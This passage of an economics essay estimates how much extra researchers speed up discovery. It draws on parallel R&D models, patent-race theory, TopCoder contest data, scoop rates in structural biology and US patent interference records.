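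Lipton and Regan did not fully believe the answer, because shared discoveries seemed more common than that in the fields they knew best. In a comment on their post, the mathematician Timothy Gowers called it "obviously wrong" to treat the provers as independent. He wrote that problems often become approachable because someone else has supplied a new tool, as the Poincaré conjecture became much easier after Richard Hamilton's work. Another reader pointed out that in the autumn of 1984 four groups, all inspired by Vaughan Jones's recent work, announced the same new polynomial for classifying knots within a few days of one another. A long wait for a proof can therefore be a poor guide to the chance of a collision, because almost nobody may make a serious attempt for 25 years and then half a dozen people may make one in the same month. A λ based on the long-run average would be far too high for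 that month, which is when extra researchers are most likely to join.

Historians mostly write about important discoveries, which also distorts the lists. Clancy concludes that repeats are fairly common for ideas that people already know will be important and much less common for the rest, so the lists will exaggerate the share of all discoveries that people repeat. But correcting for this may overstate λ. If discoveries differ in value, the derivation still works with each one weighted by its value, and λ becomes the share of total value that comes from singletons, instead of the share of discoveries. If most progress comes from a few big ideas that everybody is pursuing, λ could be low even in a field where 94 percent of discoveries are singletons.

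In a large expansion, the assumption most likely to fail is that newcomers spread over problems in the same way as existing researchers. That assumption gave a λ of 0.63 in the example with 900 obscure problems and 100 fashionable ones. If all the newcomers go to the obscure problems, each adds 1.5 times as much as the average researcher. If they all go to the fashionable ones, each adds less than a tenth as much. The count of singletons cannot distinguish these outcomes, because it depends on where the existing researchers looked. Cunningham and Shetty have since used apple picking to model AI agents, whose choice of where to look depends heavily on how developers train and direct them.

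## Patent races and parallel projects, 1961 to 2011

Price's apple-picking model leaves out money, and economists who added it drew two contrasting lessons. Richard Nelson, who had worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, argued in 1961 that a sponsor should often pay several teams to attempt the same job, because nobody can tell in advance which will succeed. From 1968 on, Yoram Barzel and others argued that the prize for an invention draws too much effort into the race for it. These lessons are compatible because Nelson considered one buyer who pays for every attempt and keeps the best, while Barzel and his successors considered rivals who each count only their own costs and winnings.

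### Nelson's fighter aircraft

Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, sets out Nelson's main example. The Air Force wants a new fighter and has several designs to choose from. Building and testing a prototype of each design costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Each test has a 40 percent chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months of work. Otherwise the design is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force develops one good design if it finds any, and otherwise a poor one. Averaging over the possible test results gives the following.

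| Prototypes | Chance of a good design | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
| 2 at once | 64% | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| 3 at once | 78% | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| 4 at once | 87% | $96.5 million | 43.9 months |
| 5 at once | 92% | $103.9 million | 42.3 months |
| Up to 3, one after another | 78% | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

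The second prototype saves more than it costs, because a good design saves $50 million later. The third costs slightly more than it saves but brings the aircraft forward by four months. Nelson assumed that each month of delay costs the Air Force $1 million, which makes three prototypes the best choice. He concluded that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts". General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile program, insisted that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. In Nelson's example, that is true of adding a second prototype, but each later one costs more than it saves.

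Scherer objects that Nelson compared building several prototypes at once only with building one. The Air Force could also build one, start a second only if the first turned out poor, and start a third only if the second did too. The last row of the table shows this plan, which is the cheapest and the slowest. It saves $7.6 million compared with building two prototypes at once but takes 15 months longer, so it is worthwhile only if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars.

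Duplication is cheap in this example because it happens early, when a prototype costs a tenth to a fifth of the development that follows. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) had already made this a condition for running parallel projects, along with a large technical advance and uncertainty about which design is best. The American atomic bomb program met the last two conditions but not the first. In May 1942 officials expected each of five ways of producing bomb material to cost about $100 million, and they carried four of them into production. A few months earlier, the two favorites had been gaseous diffusion and centrifuges. Centrifuges proved unworkable at the time, and the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb came from diffusion combined with electromagnetic separation.

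Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, considered the simplest case, in which each approach takes one period and has the same chance of success, and a second success is worth nothing. If ten approaches each have a 20 percent chance, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one works. A sponsor who tries them in turn and stops at the first success uses 4.5 approaches over 4.5 periods on average. Trying all ten at once takes one period, so ten times the effort per period makes the project 4.5 times faster, which corresponds to a λ of 0.65. Adding an eleventh approach would raise the chance of success by 2 percentage points but would not shorten the project.

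### Loury's race for one prize

A sponsor can decide when to stop adding teams, but nobody makes that decision in a patent race. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury 1979) models such a race. Each firm spends money at the start, which gives it a constant rate of success, h. If h is 0.2 a year, the firm takes 5 years on average. The chance that it has not succeeded after t years is e^(−ht), so the chance that none of n independent firms has succeeded is e^(−nht). Together the firms succeed at a rate of nh, and the first success comes after 1/(nh) years on average. The average wait is therefore inversely proportional to the number of firms, falling from 5 years for one to 6 months for ten.

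The first firm to finish takes the whole prize. If the prize is worth W on the day of the invention and r is the interest rate, one of n identical firms can expect winnings worth Wh/(nh + r) today. All n together can expect Wnh/(nh + r), which is also what the invention is worth to society if the prize reflects its full value. Suppose that W is $100 million, r is 5 percent and entering costs $4 million. (Loury lets firms choose how much to spend. Fixing the amount keeps the arithmetic simple.)

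| Teams | Average wait | Value of the invention today | Added by the last team | Expected winnings per team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | $80.0 million | $80.0 million | $80.0 million |
| 2 | 2.5 years | $88.9 million | $8.9 million | $44.4 million |
| 3 | 20 months | $92.3 million | $3.4 million | $30.8 million |
| 10 | 6 months | $97.6 million | $0.3 million | $9.8 million |
| 24 | 2.5 months | $99.0 million | $0.04 million | $4.1 million |

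A sponsor who paid for everything would stop at two teams, because a third would cost $4 million and add $3.4 million in value. But the third team enters because its own expected winnings are $30.8 million. Teams keep entering until the twenty-fourth, which spends $4 million for an expected $4.1 million and adds about $44,000 to the value of the invention. Almost all of its winnings come from reducing the other teams' chances. Together the 24 teams spend $96 million on an invention worth $99 million, for a net gain of $3 million, compared with $81 million for two teams.

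This is the gap between average and marginal returns that Jones and Williams built into their model of corporate research. *On the Direction of Innovation* gives the same explanation for excessive entry into patent races. Loury found a second source of waste. Even when the number of firms is fixed, each spends more than would be best for all of them together, because it ignores the harm its spending does to its rivals' chances. As more firms enter, each spends less, but the invention still arrives sooner.

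Inventors rarely capture the full value of what they invent, which weakens the case against entry. If the invention in the example were worth ten times the prize to society, the best number of teams would be eight. It would have to be worth about ninety times the prize to justify 24 teams. These numbers depend heavily on the interest rate. At 5 percent a year, a delay of several months matters little for a civilian invention, though it might matter a great deal in a war.

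*Optimal timing of innovations* (Barzel, 1968) argues that a race can use up the entire gain from an innovation, even with no uncertainty about who will succeed. Suppose that an innovation costs $100 million whenever someone introduces it, that its market grows by 5 percent a year and that the interest rate is 10 percent. A single owner would wait until the innovation could earn $10 million a year, enough to cover the interest on its cost. In a race, someone introduces it as soon as it can break even. It breaks even at $5 million a year, because earnings that start at that level and grow by 5 percent a year are worth $100 million at 10 percent interest. The race thus brings the innovation forward by 14 years.

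Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, likewise found that competition in research can push innovation beyond the level that is best for society. In their model, firms may also research too fast and take too few risks. Barzel and his successors agreed that extra competitors speed up invention, but argued that the extra speed can cost more than it is worth.

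### What the losers' work buys

In Loury's model, firms pay the full cost of research at the start, so a firm that loses after a week has wasted as much as one that loses after ten years. In Lee and Wilde's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1980), firms pay as they go until one of them wins, and each firm works harder as rivals join.

Paying for research as it proceeds also changes how much a race wastes. If each team's effort stays the same, one team takes 5 years on average to make the invention, while 24 teams take an average of 2.5 months, which is also 5 team-years of work. The invention costs the same and arrives 24 times sooner, although 23 of the teams produce nothing. If there is always another problem to work on, the field moves 24 times faster, so λ is 1 even though each team loses almost every race.

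This result depends on a constant rate of success, which means that a team that has worked for four years is no closer to finishing than one that started this morning. When a rival wins, the losing team therefore has no accumulated progress to lose. Screening a huge collection of chemicals at random comes close to meeting this condition. Building an aircraft doesn't meet it because each step depends on earlier ones, as when a team has to make a wing before testing it.

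Suppose every team must first complete 3 years of serial steps, then succeeds at a constant rate with an average wait of 5 years. With n teams, the first success comes after 3 + 5/n years on average.

| Teams | Average time | Speed compared with one team | λ at that size | Team-years spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 years | 1 | 0.63 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 years | 2.0 | 0.25 | 20 |
| 50 | 3.1 years | 2.6 | 0.03 | 155 |

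Here λ is the share of the total time that additional teams can still shorten, which is 5 of the 8 years for one team and 0.1 of the 3.1 years for fifty. No number of teams can make the project more than 2.7 times as fast, as Amdahl's Law predicts for a job that is three-eighths serial. Growing from one team to five doubles the speed, which gives an estimated λ of 0.43. Extrapolating from that estimate would predict that fifty teams go 5.4 times as fast as one, but they go only 2.6 times as fast. Nelson's fighter also has a minimum development time, since even a good design takes 40 months from the first prototype.

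Adding teams could shorten the time the serial steps take if some teams get through them faster than others, because a larger field is more likely to include a very fast team. There is probably still a minimum time that no team can beat.

### Attempts that fail together

Extra teams add even less when their chances of success are linked. If Scherer's ten approaches are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89 percent. If five teams pursue one idea and five pursue another, and teams with the same idea succeed or fail together, the chance falls to 36 percent. In the race with a minimum time, if fifty teams follow only five approaches and teams with the same approach finish together, they take 4 years on average, the same as five teams.

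*The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) shows that competition encourages this kind of bunching. Society benefits whoever solves the problem, but each competitor wants to be the one who does. Suppose that two teams use the same approach, which has a 50 percent chance of working, and that they split the prize if both succeed. Each can expect a quarter of the prize. If one team switches to an independent approach that is equally good, the chance that somebody succeeds rises from 50 to 75 percent, and the switching team's expected share rises from 25 to 37.5 percent. Its rival's expected share rises by the same amount. The switching team therefore receives half of the benefit but bears the whole cost, so too few teams switch.

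Dasgupta and Maskin concluded that competing teams choose projects that are too similar and produce too many of Merton's multiples. They did not think a sponsor should therefore fund only one team, and wrote that "parallelism need not imply waste". They also mention the opposite case, in which only one route leads to the answer and nobody knows which. If someone makes sure that five teams each take a different one of five possible routes, one team is certain to succeed, and each team adds as much as the first. Five independent attempts with a 20 percent chance each would produce at least one success 67 percent of the time.

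It is unclear whether one large organization would spread its attempts more widely than many small ones. In Scherer's computer experiments, 100 darts thrown at random at 100 targets produced about 36 repeated hits, as in Price's model, and he thought repeats would be more common if a single organization favored certain broad approaches. *If You Had One Shot* (Arora, Hasan and Miles, 2025) presents drug industry data that suggest the opposite. Firms that can afford only one experiment tend to choose the most promising approach, as everybody else does, while firms with several experiments diversify. A one-standard-deviation increase in the variety of the experiments' biological targets was associated with a 25.9 percentage point higher chance that at least one experiment reached human trials. If this is right, ten attempts by one firm may be worth more than one attempt by each of ten firms.

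### A test on software contests

Nelson's lesson and Loury's conflict in the contests that companies run to solve technical problems. *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2008) models such contests. In the model, each additional contestant adds another chance at an outstanding solution but makes the others less likely to win, which gives them less reason to try hard.

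Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, measured both effects with records from TopCoder, a company that holds regular programming contests. In each contest, programmers had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and a computer scored their code for correctness and speed. TopCoder divided the entrants, often several hundred, into virtual rooms of at most 20 people, who competed mainly against others in the same room. Many rooms received the same problem but differed slightly in size, usually between 15 and 20 people. Most of this variation arose because the entrants did not divide evenly and because some registrants did not turn up, which the others could not see.

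The data cover 645 problems in the company's elite division between 2001 and 2007, and 9,661 pairings of a room with a problem. Boudreau and colleagues compared rooms working on the same problem and adjusted for the past ratings of the people in them. About half of the problems belonged to a single area of programming with a standard method of solution. For one of these, contestants had to calculate how far a stack of playing cards could reach over the edge of a table, and 82 percent of the submissions were correct. The rest combined several areas. One, about basketball tactics, drew on geometry, graph theory and other mathematics, and only 47 of the 338 people who opened it produced a working solution.

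| Change for each extra contestant | Average score in the room | Best score in the room |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | −4.6 points | −0.9 points (indistinguishable from zero) |
| Problems in one area | −8.1 points | −5.5 points |
| Problems in several areas | −2.3 points | +2.2 points |

Each extra contestant lowered the average score, which was about 283 points, by about 1.6 percent. The 90th-percentile score fell more, by 9.4 points. The best score barely changed, because the extra chance of an outstanding solution offset the weaker performance of everyone else. On routine problems it did not, and each additional contestant made the best solution slightly worse.

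The gain on mixed problems is less certain than the loss on routine ones. The difference between the two types was statistically significant, but the 2.2-point gain is the sum of two estimates, and Boudreau and colleagues did not test whether it differs from zero. The gain is also small. If points measured progress, it would imply a λ of roughly 0.1, compared with about −0.3 for routine problems. Because the rooms held 15 to 20 people, the results don't measure the effect of a second or third contestant, who would probably matter far more.

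Boudreau and colleagues inferred the loss of effort from the lower scores, since all contestants had the same 75 minutes and nobody could observe how hard they concentrated. The explanation is plausible, and the loss was just as large in contests without cash prizes, where rank and reputation were at stake. But in theory, a larger field need not reduce effort. Korpeoglu (2015) points out that it also raises the standard of the likely runner-up, so a contestant has to work harder to win. If this effect existed at TopCoder, it was weaker than the one that reduced effort.

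This discouragement would not affect researchers whose pay doesn't depend on beating one another, or copies of an AI agent that a developer runs on the same task before keeping the best result. For them, the TopCoder averages probably overstate the harm of adding another researcher or copy.

### How much one more team adds

Entry is excessive in Loury's sense when additional speed costs more than it is worth. λ measures only the additional speed, so there can be too many entrants at any value of λ. Loury's 24 teams are far more than the prize justifies, yet λ is 1 if they pay as they go and each has a constant rate of success. If the work includes 3 years of serial steps, λ is close to zero for 50 teams, even if the prize is valuable enough to justify paying for all of them.

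An extra team brings an invention forward only if it finishes first, and then only by its lead over the runner-up. With n equally good teams, the time each saves on average is therefore its chance of winning, 1/n, multiplied by the average gap between the first and second finishers. In a race between two of the 5-year teams, the gap averages 5 years, so each team saves 2.5 years. With fifty teams and 3 years of serial steps, the gap averages 37 days and each team saves less than one day. This rule doesn't require a constant rate of success or independent attempts, but it assumes that the remaining teams would have worked just as hard in a smaller field.

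Estimating λ therefore requires the average gap between winner and runner-up over many races, including those in which the runner-up gave up after hearing that the other had won. A single close finish, such as that of the two proofs of July 2026, is not enough.

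## How often scientists are scooped, 1974 to 2025

A scientist is scooped when a rival publishes the same result first. Scooped scientists are easier to study than inventors who lose patent races, because the scientists often publish anyway, and those who don't can be surveyed. Most of the losing inventors leave no record, so nobody can tell how far behind they were.

### Hagstrom's survey

In the spring of 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 American academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. According to *Competition in Science* (1974), more than 60 percent said another scientist had published a discovery of theirs first at least once in their careers, and about a third worried it would happen to their current work. Clancy gives the exact figure as 63 percent, with 16 percent scooped more than once.

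Career totals don't give a rate per project, so Clancy uses another question from Hagstrom's survey. When Hagstrom asked about current research, 1.2 percent of respondents said somebody had already beaten them to it. If respondents were halfway through their projects on average, and the risk is constant throughout a project, about 2.5 percent of projects are scooped.

That estimate may well be too low, because a scientist who learns of a rival's paper may drop the project, which then no longer counts as current research. The career figure also suggests a higher rate. At 2.5 percent a project, a scientist needs about 39 projects to have a 63 percent chance of at least one scoop, and someone with 20 projects would need a rate of nearly 5 percent. But the respondents decided for themselves what counted as the same discovery, and some probably included papers that overlapped only in part.

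The 16 percent who had been scooped more than once is also oddly small. If every scientist had the same random chance of being scooped, and 63 percent had been scooped at least once, then 26 percent would have been scooped more than once. Unequal risk would make that figure higher still, and Hagstrom found that scientists who published a lot and were cited often were more likely to have been scooped. Scientists may choose less crowded problems after being scooped once, or they may remember one bad experience and forget the rest.

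### Papers that others cite as a pair

In 2020, the management scholar Michaël Bikard used citations to identify simultaneous discoveries. He reasoned that two papers probably report the same idea if later papers regularly cite them together inside one pair of parentheses. He found 10,927 such "idea twins" in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The twins have similar wording, came out close together and often appear back to back in the same issue of a journal, which is one way editors acknowledge a tie.

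The 10,927 pairs amount to about 0.04 percent of the 29.3 million papers in PubMed, but this is not a rate of simultaneous discovery. Bikard's method can find a pair only if each paper has at least five citations and the full text of at least three papers citing both is available. Nobody has counted how many papers could meet these conditions. The true rate is below 3 percent if at least one paper in 80 could, which seems likely. Clancy argues that it is well under 3 percent if at least one in a hundred could, but one percent of PubMed is 293,000 papers, and 10,927 pairs would be 3.7 percent of that.

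The method also misses lopsided races. If one paper gets nearly all the citations, or the losing team never publishes, later authors have no pair to cite together.

### Races in the Protein Data Bank

*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies structural biology, a field where even scooped projects leave records. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, mostly by growing protein crystals, firing X-rays at them and fitting a model to the resulting pattern. Journals require them to deposit the finished structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive keeps each deposit secret until the paper appears, usually two to six months later, and releases it after a year if no paper does. It therefore includes finished work that no journal published.

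Hill and Stein counted two projects as a race if the proteins' amino acid sequences were at least 50 percent similar and each team had deposited its structure before the other's became public, so neither could have copied the other. The team whose structure came out first won.

In one race, teams at the University of California, Irvine, and Leiden University both worked out how the enzyme cytochrome P450cam binds to a partner protein. Leiden collected its X-ray data in February 2012, seven months before Irvine did, but Irvine deposited its structure on March 27, 2013, a week before Leiden. Irvine's structure became public in June and Leiden's in August. The Irvine paper appeared in *Science* and drew 52 citations in five years, while Leiden's appeared in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and drew 39. The Leiden team added a note that Irvine's arrangement was "essentially identical with ours".

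Hill and Stein found 1,611 races among 67,297 projects between 1999 and 2017. These races involved 3,279 projects, or 5 percent of the total, and 1,668 projects lost, or 2.5 percent of the total. In a slightly larger sample, they put the chance of being scooped at 2.9 percent, the figure that Clancy quotes. They excluded races in which the projects finished within two weeks of each other and pairs that a journal printed as companion papers, so their count omits many of the ties that Bikard's method is best at finding.

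In the archive, the losing team's structure came out an average of 0.36 years after the winner's, so the winning team's work made these protein structures available about four months earlier.

### What losing costs, and what scientists expect

Losers of races in structural biology do much better than in patent race models such as Loury's, which assume that the winner takes everything. Of the winning projects, 88 percent led to a publication, and the losers were only 2.6 percentage points less likely to publish. The losers were 6 points less likely to reach one of the ten leading journals, compared with 32 percent of winners who did, and drew 21 percent fewer citations over five years. The loser therefore gets about 44 percent of the two papers' combined citations.

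Journal placement explains nearly three quarters of the citation gap. Ninety percent of the scooped papers that reached journals like *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell* were already under review when the rival's structure appeared. Over the next five years, the scooped scientists' other papers drew 20 percent fewer citations, and the newer ones among them drew 34 percent fewer.

In September 2019 Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project, and 822 replied.

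| | What biologists expected | All races in the archive | Races most like the imagined one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first | 27% | 2.9% | 8.1% |
| Chance that a scooped paper is published | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost | 59% | 21% | 13.5% |

The respondents were too pessimistic on every measure. Some of the difference in the first row may come from definitions, since a biologist could feel scooped by a paper whose overlap the archive doesn't register. The response rate was also low, as only 9 percent of the people Hill and Stein emailed answered. Fear of being scooped may help keep the real rate low, if it steers people away from proteins they expect others to be working on.

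### Crowding and haste

Scientists do not all steer away. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied which proteins draw the crowds and what happens to the work. Hill and Stein (2024), in a draft of *Race to the Bottom*, set out the reasoning in a model with two scientists, each of whom decides how much to invest in starting a project and then how long to work on it. A scientist who works for a time m can expect

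e^(−rm) · P · Q(m) · [π θ₁ + (1 − π) θ₂]

P is the project's potential, and Q(m) is its quality, which rises with the time spent on it. The chance of finishing first is π, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the shares of credit for finishing first and second. The term e^(−rm) discounts later rewards at rate r. Working longer improves Q but lowers π whenever a rival might be working on the same project. Because P multiplies everything else, higher potential alone gives no reason to hurry. But both scientists invest more in starting a project with high potential, which makes a rival more likely, so each stops sooner.

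To test this, Hill and Stein took 20,434 structures that were the first of their kind and predicted each one's citations from facts available beforehand, such as the organism it came from and how many papers had already discussed the protein. Projects on the most promising structures ended in races more than 10 percent of the time, compared with less than 6 percent for the least promising. Projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations took two and a half months less than those at the 10th to go from collecting the data to depositing the structure, out of a typical 1.8 years, and their structures scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality. The quality score combined the sharpness of the X-ray data, the fit between the model and data held back for checking, and the share of implausible bond angles.

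Allowing for protein size, in case important proteins are harder to solve, reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. The gap was also smaller among publicly funded groups whose job was to work through many varied proteins and who published only about 20 percent of their structures. These groups faced the same proteins with less reason to race, so haste explains the gap better than difficulty does.

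Later teams repaired most of the damage, usually by running the experiment again. Hill and Stein estimate that this rework has cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971, at $120,000 a structure. Their widest range is $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. The first range equals 19,000 to 55,000 structures, in an archive of somewhat more than 150,000. That is many times the number of projects that lost races, but none of the rework counts as a scoop, because the later teams had already seen the first structure. To the extent that a larger field races more, this rework lowers λ without appearing in any count of simultaneous discoveries. The benefit was that structures of the leading proteins arrived two and a half months earlier.

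### From a scoop rate to λ

Clancy concludes that roughly 2 to 3 percent of papers have an independent twin. He reached this range by judgment, rather than by averaging, from Hagstrom's adjusted 2.5 percent, Hill and Stein's 2.9 percent, and 5.6 percent from the count of new scientific terms. He adjusted the last figure down because one author might have used the same new term in several papers.

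Under the singleton rule, λ is the share of discoveries that only one team makes. If rivals scoop 3 projects in 100, there are 3 losers, 3 winners and 94 projects without a rival. That makes 97 discoveries, 94 of them singletons, so λ is 0.97. Doubling the number of researchers would then multiply output by 1.96. At a scoop rate of 2 percent, λ is 0.98.

These figures undercount scoops because they include only cases in which both teams had nearly finished. Among the protein projects with usable dates, 979 teams lost after depositing a structure and 1,778 lost earlier, between collecting their X-ray data and depositing. Counting both groups gives about 2.8 losers for every one in the main figures. The data also omit teams that lost while still trying to grow crystals, which can be the slowest step, and unpublished repeats in other fields.

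The share of projects that end in a race also depends on which projects are counted. Most of the 67,297 projects were follow-up studies of proteins whose general shape was already public, so nobody could be first to find it. Among projects that determined a protein's first structure, 7 percent ended in a race.

| Discoveries counted | Share with a known rival | λ |
|---|---|---|
| All protein projects | 2.5% | 0.98 |
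| All protein projects, including teams that lost before depositing | about 7% | 0.92 |
| First structures only | 7% | 0.93 |
| The most promising first structures | over 10% | below 0.90 |
| First structures, including teams that lost before depositing | about 20% | about 0.80 |

The last row assumes that the ratio of early to late losers is the same among first structures as in the rest of the data. The estimate is rough, but a λ of 0.8 for new structures is easier to defend than 0.97, and λ should be lower still for the most sought-after proteins. Structural biology may be an unfavorable case, though. Its questions have one right answer, and 80 percent of the structural biologists surveyed said they rarely or never circulate results before publication. In fields where people choose among many methods or talk more freely, fewer teams should duplicate each other's work.

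Scientists sometimes repeat a discovery without knowing it. In 1996 Rakesh Vohra and Dean Foster published a paper on how a random investor could beat a group of professional stock pickers. Kolata (2006) reports in *Pity the Scientist Who Discovers the Discovered* that they later learned others had made the same discovery at least 16 times since the 1950s, and that none of the authors had known of the others' work. These are rediscoveries rather than races, so they lower λ only if the literature becomes harder to search as it grows.

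A single measurement of the scoop rate also doesn't show how repeats increase as a field grows. Hagstrom's estimate and Hill and Stein's are about four decades apart, and research effort grew roughly sixfold in that time if it rose by the 4.3 percent a year that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives. In Price's apple model, with a fixed number of apples, a sixfold increase would have raised a scoop rate of 2.5 percent to about 14 percent, but the measured rate hardly changed. The two estimates cover different fields and use different methods, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that new problems appeared about as fast as new researchers. New problems would not keep pace with a sudden expansion. If the number of problems stayed fixed, a λ of 0.97 today would mean that ten times as many researchers could work 7.7 times as fast, and that no number of researchers could work more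 than 17 times as fast.

### Would anyone else have found it?

Clancy supposes that a project takes a year and that each year brings a 2 to 3 percent chance that somebody else publishes the result. If the original scientist gives up, the chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is between 54 and 67 percent. On these numbers, most researchers bring their findings forward by decades, rather than by the four months that separate racing biologists. With a yearly chance of 10 percent, as might hold for an important problem, the chance that the result is still unpublished after 20 years falls to 12 percent.

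The calculation treats the chance as constant, which Clancy himself doubts, but it can be checked against history. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and citations to the other side's work fell by 85 percent relative to their earlier share. The titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike each year until the war ended, which we wouldn't expect if scientists were all bound for the same discoveries. American mathematicians were similarly surprised when the Soviet Union opened up. Persi Diaconis of Harvard, who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years, found that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on problems of that kind.

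Yet the total number of mathematics papers, and the citations to them, changed little after the Soviet collapse. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas may have crossed the border anyway, or that both sides had found them independently. Independent discovery would fit the protein data, where the most promising targets are the most likely to have rival teams working on them.

### What a second result is worth

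Some editors disagree with the singleton rule, which gives a scooped project no value. In 2018 *PLOS Biology* announced that it would consider papers that confirm or extend a recently published study, on the ground that "summiting Everest second is still an incredible achievement". A team that reaches the same answer without knowing of the first has replicated the result, and with less bias than usual, since it had no result to aim at. Leiden's structure was a good example, because the team used magnetic resonance as well as crystals, while Irvine had linked the two proteins together chemically.

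Suppose the second result is worth a fraction v of the first. If 7 of every 100 discoveries have two discoverers, total output is 100 + 7v. Removing one project at random costs a full discovery in 93 cases and only v in 14, so

λ = (93 + 14v) / (100 + 7v)

This is 0.93 if the second paper has no value (v = 0). It is 0.97 if the second paper has half the value of the first (v = 0.5), which recovers about half of the loss.

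A v of one half seems too high for protein structures. The loser's substantial share of citations is weak evidence for it, because citations measure credit, and most of the citation gap depends on which journal accepted the paper. The losers' structures were about as good as the winners', so they confirmed the first result without improving on it. The archive also automatically checks every structure against the team's own data, which gives readers some assurance before any second team reports. v could be much higher in a field without such checks, or in one where a single experiment can easily mislead.

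Teams scooped early in their work waste less effort but are less useful as replicators. Hill and Stein found that teams still working when the rival's structure appeared took 1.4 years longer than teams that had already deposited theirs, put more proteins into their papers and wrote more about what the protein does. They were also 8 percentage points more likely to use a technique that starts from a similar known structure. By then that could be the winner's structure, in which case the new one would not be an independent check on it.

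Accidental replication is also poorly targeted. Rival teams most often duplicate each other's work on problems that everybody expects to be important. In protein research, those results are the most likely to be rushed, so some of the checking happens where it is needed. But both papers come from hurried teams, and a second team is rarely working on findings whose importance becomes clear only later.

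## Repeated inventions in patent records, 2004 to 2025

Patent applications leave a record of lost races because an examiner compares each one with earlier applications. Structural biology has a similar record because journals require researchers to deposit their structures. Until March 2013, when two inventors claimed the same invention, the United States gave the patent to whoever had invented it first, so the Patent Office sometimes had to investigate who that was. The patent now goes to the first inventor to file, as *Patent Law's Short-Lived Era of Normalcy* (2026) explains.

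### Contests over who invented first

Lawyers called such an investigation an interference. An examiner opened one after noticing that two applications claimed the same thing, or after one of the parties pointed out the overlap. The party that filed first was presumed to have invented first unless the other proved otherwise.

Kingston (2004), in *Light on simultaneous invention from US Patent Office "Interference" records*, put the number of interference cases at about 200 a year. He examined 270 files with at least one non-American party and another 101 with at least one European party. Individuals who happened to have the same insight were rare. Most of the parties were among the largest and most advanced firms in the world, and they had often responded to a common stimulus, such as an academic talk at a specialist conference.

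*Competition, innovation and racing for priority* (Cohen and Ishii, 2005) used a random sample of 668 interferences that began between 1988 and 1994. It estimated that 6.3 of every thousand applications that led to patents were involved in an interference. The rate was about 50 per thousand in biotechnology, 9 in chemicals and 3 in computers. The median company in the sample held 110 patents, compared with one for all patent holders.

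They took the differences between fields as evidence of racing, since the rate was highest where patents protect a product well, as they do for a molecule. Accidental duplication would have produced similar rates in every field. If firms had used interferences mainly to harass competitors, the pattern should have resembled that of infringement lawsuits, which were unusually common for computer patents. Unsettled law may have contributed to the rate in biotechnology, where 18 percent of the cases ended with both parties keeping their claims, usually because they had made different inventions.

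The two parties filed 11 months apart on average, so the winner's lead brought the invention forward by perhaps 11 months, compared with four months for protein structures. This estimate is rough because filing dates are not invention dates. The party that filed second won 28 percent of the cases.

A rival can also lead a firm to file sooner for a patent on an invention it already has. Cohen and Ishii estimated that established firms, which may prefer to delay a product that would compete with their own, filed about two years earlier when a challenger had already filed. The estimate is based on 49 cases and an assumed formula for how firms weigh the benefits of delay against the risk of losing. If it is right, a second team can bring an invention to the public sooner without speeding up the research.

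Interferences later became much rarer. Clancy divides 1,329 decisions from 1998 to 2014 by 6.3 million patents and gets 0.02 percent, which Brian Potter mistakenly repeats as a yearly rate. The percentage is probably too low, because each case involved at least two applications and the 6.3 million seems to include applications that never became patents. The law professor Mark Lemley's figure of about 200,000 patents a year would give 3.4 million over the 17 years. With both corrections, the share is about 0.08 percent, still an eighth of the earlier rate.

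The most likely reason for such low numbers is that contests were rarely worth the expense. An interference typically cost more than $650,000 in attorney fees, and in fiscal year 2007 only seven interferences gave the patent to the second party to file. Most second filers were better off giving up the disputed claims. Rivals who knew about each other also had a reason to keep quiet, because from 1984 the Patent Office could rule that neither of them deserved a patent. It did so in about 6 percent of the sampled cases.

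### Rivals that examiners find

Many more repeats appear in examiners' letters to applicants. If an earlier document describes everything in a claim, the examiner rejects the claim for lack of novelty and names the document. In *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?* (2017), an early version of a study published in 2020, Thompson and Kuhn searched 4.2 million such letters by computer for rejections based on another application filed less than 18 months earlier. The Patent Office normally keeps applications secret for that long, so the second applicant could not have read the first.

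In April 2005, Cardiac Pacemakers applied for a patent on a way of detecting events in the heart, and Pacesetter followed eight months later. Both companies got patents, but the examiner refused some of Pacesetter's claims because of the earlier application.

Between 10 and 11 percent of patents were in races of this kind. The share was 15.7 percent for computers, 13 percent for communications and 4.9 percent for biotechnology, almost the reverse of their ranking by interference rate. In biotechnology, the share of patents in races was about the same as the share of applications that had gone to an interference a decade earlier, but in computers it was about fifty times as high. The two studies define the fields differently, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. A software applicant can usually narrow its claims to avoid a rival's, whereas a firm that loses the claim to a molecule may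 have nothing left. Interference rates therefore seem to reflect how much a second filer had to gain from fighting, which weakens Cohen and Ishii's case for using them to measure racing.

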